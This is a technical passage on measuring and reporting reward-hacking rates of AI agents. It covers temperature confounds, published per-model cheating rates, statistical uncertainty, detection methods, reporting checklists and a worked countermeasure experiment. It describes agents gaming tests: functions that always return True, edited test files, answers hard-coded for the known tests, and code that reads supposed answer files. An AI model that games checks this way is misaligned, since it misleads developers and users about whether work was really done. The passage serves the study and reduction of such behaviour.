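Hacking also affects entropy directly. A test function that always returns True is short and predictable, so a model that stops writing such functions and attempts long, honest solutions may have higher average entropy. Matching entropy would then lower its temperature for a reason unrelated to the sharpness of its output distribution. Measuring entropy on similar tasks that have no loophole reduces this problem.

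The main argument against comparing hacking rates at matched entropy is that people use a model at its deployed setting. If a countermeasure cuts the hacking rate at that setting from 30% to 22%, users get fewer hacks whatever the mechanism, so the rate at the deployed setting should be the main result.

The matched rate still helps the developer decide what to do next. If sharpening explains the whole improvement, the developer could have achieved it without extra training by lowering the deployed temperature to 0.67. The improvement could also disappear if someone later raised the temperature. One rate at one temperature is therefore not enough to show that training has removed a tendency to hack.

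### What published rates tell a reader

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker shows that hacking rates vary widely between current models. Its main figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant was run five times.

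The table gives seven of the published rates. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that each rate was measured at T = 1, that cheating depends on one choice between two tokens, and that the probability is the same in every run.

| Model | Published rate (%) | Calculated rate at T = 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
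| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | 70.5 |

(The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.)

On these assumptions, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at a temperature of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from Gemini 4 Neon at 1.0, so comparing low or moderate rates from different evaluations requires knowing the sampling settings. But temperature can't produce the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% in this calculation, because a hack with a probability above one half stays above one half at every temperature.

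Chance is most likely to affect the ranking of models with similar rates. If each model had completed 1,000 independent runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in 8 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 11. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 percentage points, larger than the 0.3-point gap, so it would be uncertain which model cheats more often.

Applying the results to other scenarios adds more uncertainty, because only 25 were tested. In the worst case, a model either always or never cheats in a given scenario. The standard errors would then be about 5 points for Gemini 4 Neon and 8 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the standard error would be about 10 points, which is far too small to explain its distance from the top of the ranking.

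Small rates can still matter to users. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate "very close to 0%", since agents get many chances to cheat each day. With 50 independent chances a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which compares 13 models, reports both its sampling settings and its uncertainty. The uncertainty matters because a difference that looks clear, such as no hacks versus four in 40 attempts each, can arise by chance. If two models were equally likely to hack and produced four hacks between them, all four would come from the same model about 12% of the time.

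The benchmark includes both single tasks and chains of tasks, so a reader also needs to know which of them a rate is based on. Its comparison also mixes a fixed temperature with provider defaults. Evaluators sometimes cannot set the temperature. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's API did not accept a custom temperature for its o-series reasoning models. The evaluator can then report "provider default, not adjustable", along with the model version and the date, because a provider may change its default. Evaluators should also report the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much some models reason before they answer.

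Published rates also depend on what evaluators count as a hack. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which agents often wrongly assumed they had been given the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as hacks because earlier training might have taught the agents to look for answers, but it acknowledged that the label was debatable. Another evaluator could decide these were not hacks and report a much lower rate for the same runs.

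Measured hacking rates also depend on the detection method. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems on which agents could edit the test files or write code that worked only for the known tests. It compared three detection methods: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A check for edited files alone would have missed agents that wrote the expected answers directly into their code.

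Reports of training experiments often omit the rollout temperature. Khalifa and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and Çağatan and Zhao all leave it out. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a model resisted an exploit or never sampled it.

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators need to watch for loopholes in their tasks as models become better at solving problems. OpenAI's advice on third-party evaluations recommends that if a larger budget would still improve a score, evaluators describe it as performance under a particular test setup and budget. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate can matter when attempts are cheap. The same applies to a search for hacks. If 1% of attempts produce a hack and each attempt costs 10 cents, finding a hack costs $10 on average.

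### What to report

The following information about a training experiment lets readers judge whether the model had a fair chance to find an exploit and whether two runs are comparable.

| Training item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint and any earlier fine-tuning | A few hacks in the fine-tuning data can make later hacking much more likely |
| Prompt, including any mention of the loophole | A hint can raise the hacking rate from near zero to near 100% |
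| Rollout temperature, top-p threshold and any schedule | They determine which exploits can appear and how often |
| Temperature used in the loss | A mismatch with the sampler can change the policy even when all rewards are equal |
| Problems per step, rollouts per problem and number of steps | They set the number of chances to discover an exploit |
| Learning rate, updates per batch, clipping limits, and entropy or KL terms | They affect how fast an exploit spreads and how fast entropy falls |
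| Policy entropy at T = 1 on fixed prompts, with the averaging method | It shows whether the runs became sharper by different amounts |
| Result of every training run, with its random seed | One run can't show how much results vary by chance |

An evaluation report needs a second list, even if the same researchers trained the model, because test settings often differ from training settings.

| Evaluation item | Reason |
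|---|---|
| Model version or checkpoint, and test date | Providers can update a model or its defaults |
| Temperature and top-p threshold, or "provider default" | They can change the rate and the ranking |
| Reasoning effort, and limits on tokens or steps | They affect how many attempts reach an answer |
| Prompt, tools and agent software | They determine which hacks are possible and how obvious they are |
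| Number of tasks and attempts per task | Repeated attempts at a few tasks say little about other tasks |
| Definition of a hack, and the detector's error rates | A rare hack can be less common than a false alarm |
| Counts of hacks, honest solutions, failures and unfinished runs | Readers can then calculate the rate with any denominator |
| Value of k for any-of-k rates | The rate rises with the number of attempts |
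| Confidence interval, and whether it covers attempts, tasks or training runs | An interval that treats all attempts as independent is usually too narrow |
| Hack counts for each task | They separate a model that hacks occasionally everywhere from one that hacks constantly on a few tasks |

If a paper has room for only one table of results, counts for each task are the most useful, because a reader can calculate average and any-of-k rates from them.

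These counts also allow a better comparison of two released models. Since both models face the same tasks, one can subtract their hacking rates on each task and calculate a confidence interval from the differences. For models A and B at T = 1, the average difference is 10 points. Even if the evaluator sampled each task so often that both models' hack probabilities were known exactly, the 95% interval for tasks of this kind would run from about −6 to 26 points with 30 tasks, and from about 5 to 15 points with 300.

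### A minimal experiment

A basic test of a countermeasure needs two groups of training runs, one with the countermeasure and one without. All runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems, rollout temperature, entropy controls and number of steps. Five seeds per group is a reasonable minimum, although only fairly large effects will be detectable. Each run should log policy entropy at T = 1 on the same fixed prompts.

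The experimenter then tests every final model on the same 200 held-out tasks at three temperatures, which could be 0, 0.6 and 1 if the product samples at T = 1. With one greedy attempt per task at T = 0 and eight at each of the other temperatures, each model makes 3,400 attempts. That is less than 2% of the rollouts in a 200-step training run with 1,024 rollouts per step. If the two groups differ in entropy, the experimenter should add a fourth temperature chosen to match their entropy.

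Choosing the main outcome before looking at the results is important because having several temperatures and denominators gives an experimenter many chances to find a favourable comparison. The hacking rate at the sampling settings used in deployment, as a share of all attempts, is a good default.

Suppose the experiment gives the hacking rates below, as percentages of all attempts. At T = 1, the temperature-adjusted entropy averages 0.30 nats without the countermeasure and 0.20 with it. Raising the temperature of the countermeasure models to 1.4 brings their entropy to 0.30.

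| Run | No countermeasure, T = 1 | Countermeasure, T = 1 | Countermeasure, T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 27 | 33 |
| 2 | 41 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 29 | 31 | 37 |
| 4 | 38 | 25 | 31 |
| 5 | 33 | 20 | 27 |
| Mean | 35 | 25 | 31 |

At the deployed temperature of 1, the countermeasure lowers the average rate by 10 points. Because the countermeasure acts on whole training runs, the confidence interval should come from the variation between runs. The variances within the two groups are 21.5 and 18.5, so the standard error of the difference is

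√(21.5/5 + 18.5/5) = 2.8 points

With five runs per group, a 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 3.5 to 16.5 points. The countermeasure probably works at the deployed setting, but its effect could be small or large.

Treating all 8,000 attempts in each group as independent would give an interval of 8.6 to 11.4 points. This interval is less than a quarter as wide, and it is far too narrow because it ignores differences between training runs.

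At matched entropy, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 10.5. The interval includes both zero and 10 points, so this result doesn't show that sharpening explains the whole effect.

The estimate of the change from T = 1 to T = 1.4 is much more precise because it compares each trained model with itself. The hacking rate rises by 6 points on average, with an interval from 5.1 to 6.9. If matching is a fair way to remove the effect of sharpening, sharpening accounts for about 6 of the 10 points. The remaining 4 points might reflect a weaker tendency to hack, but runs vary so much that an experiment would need about 20 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.
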